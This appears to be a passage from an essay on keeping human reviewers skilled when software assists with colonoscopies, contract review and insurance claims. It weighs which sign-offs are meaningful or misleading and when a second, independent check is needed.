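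It may also be wrong to put patients at risk so that doctors can practise. In the pooled trials, colonoscopy software raised the detection rate by eight percentage points. If a clinic turns the software off for 200 of its 1,000 patients, doctors will miss adenomas in about 16 more people. That might be justified if the practice makes the doctors much better in other cases, but no study has shown that it does. Until one does, the clinic would do better to have its doctors practise on recorded examinations and keep the software on for patients. The objection is much weaker for contracts, because the lawyer can review a draft unaided and then run the software before anyone signs.

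Employers may refuse to pay for these measures, especially if clients bear most of the harm. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation that has the intermediate software and pays for only 30% of the harm won't voluntarily keep enough skill to find half of the errors during a failure, because that would mean spending an extra 0.117 per period, in the model's units.

Some employers, such as Deloitte and KPMG, will pay to train beginners, who may become their managers. Firms are harder to persuade to spend money on experienced staff whose work still looks good. Clients or insurers could give them a commercial reason to test these staff by asking to see results from unaided tests. They would have to insist that someone outside the firm prepare the cases, since a firm that writes its own test can make it easy.

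### When fewer people, or nobody, should sign

A firm that can't afford to keep all 30 of its lawyers in practice could have three of them spend half their time drafting, and send those three the contracts where unfamiliar wording could cost a client a lot. The other lawyers would handle the rest without claiming to have verified every indemnity. This suits work in which errors are rare but serious and the reviewer needs experience to recognise them, such as checking unusual liability clauses, novel aircraft systems or difficult scans.

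The weakness of this arrangement is that someone has to decide which contracts are unusual. If the software sorts them, it may classify the oven contract as routine, and the specialists will never see it. So the firm should also send them a random sample of the contracts the software classified as routine. It has to train successors too, or it will lose the skill when the three specialists retire.

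For some checks, a human sign-off adds nothing. A program can compare the delivery date in the emails with the one in the draft more reliably than a tired lawyer can. It can also match invoices to orders or check that a form is complete, as long as the firm tests the program regularly and mistakes are easy to reverse. The firm can take responsibility for the result and let someone stop the process when a problem appears, without asking a person to certify that she has checked 400 invoices.

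A sign-off can mislead even when the decision matters a great deal. If the reporting on Cigna is right, its doctors' signatures suggested a medical judgement that the doctors hadn't made. The insurer would have been more truthful if it had said that a program flagged the claim, and then either paid it or had a doctor read the file. Denying claims automatically without a doctor's signature would be honest, but patients would be no better off, and state law may forbid it.

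Employers also shouldn't rely on a signature when reviewers must catch nearly every error. Gan and Gan calculate that reviewers who had to find 99% of errors without the software, with 5% false alarms, would need more than six times the trained skill of those who find 50%. Few employers could maintain that level of skill. If missing even one error in a hundred is unacceptable, the employer needs a second, independent check or has to stop the work when the software fails.
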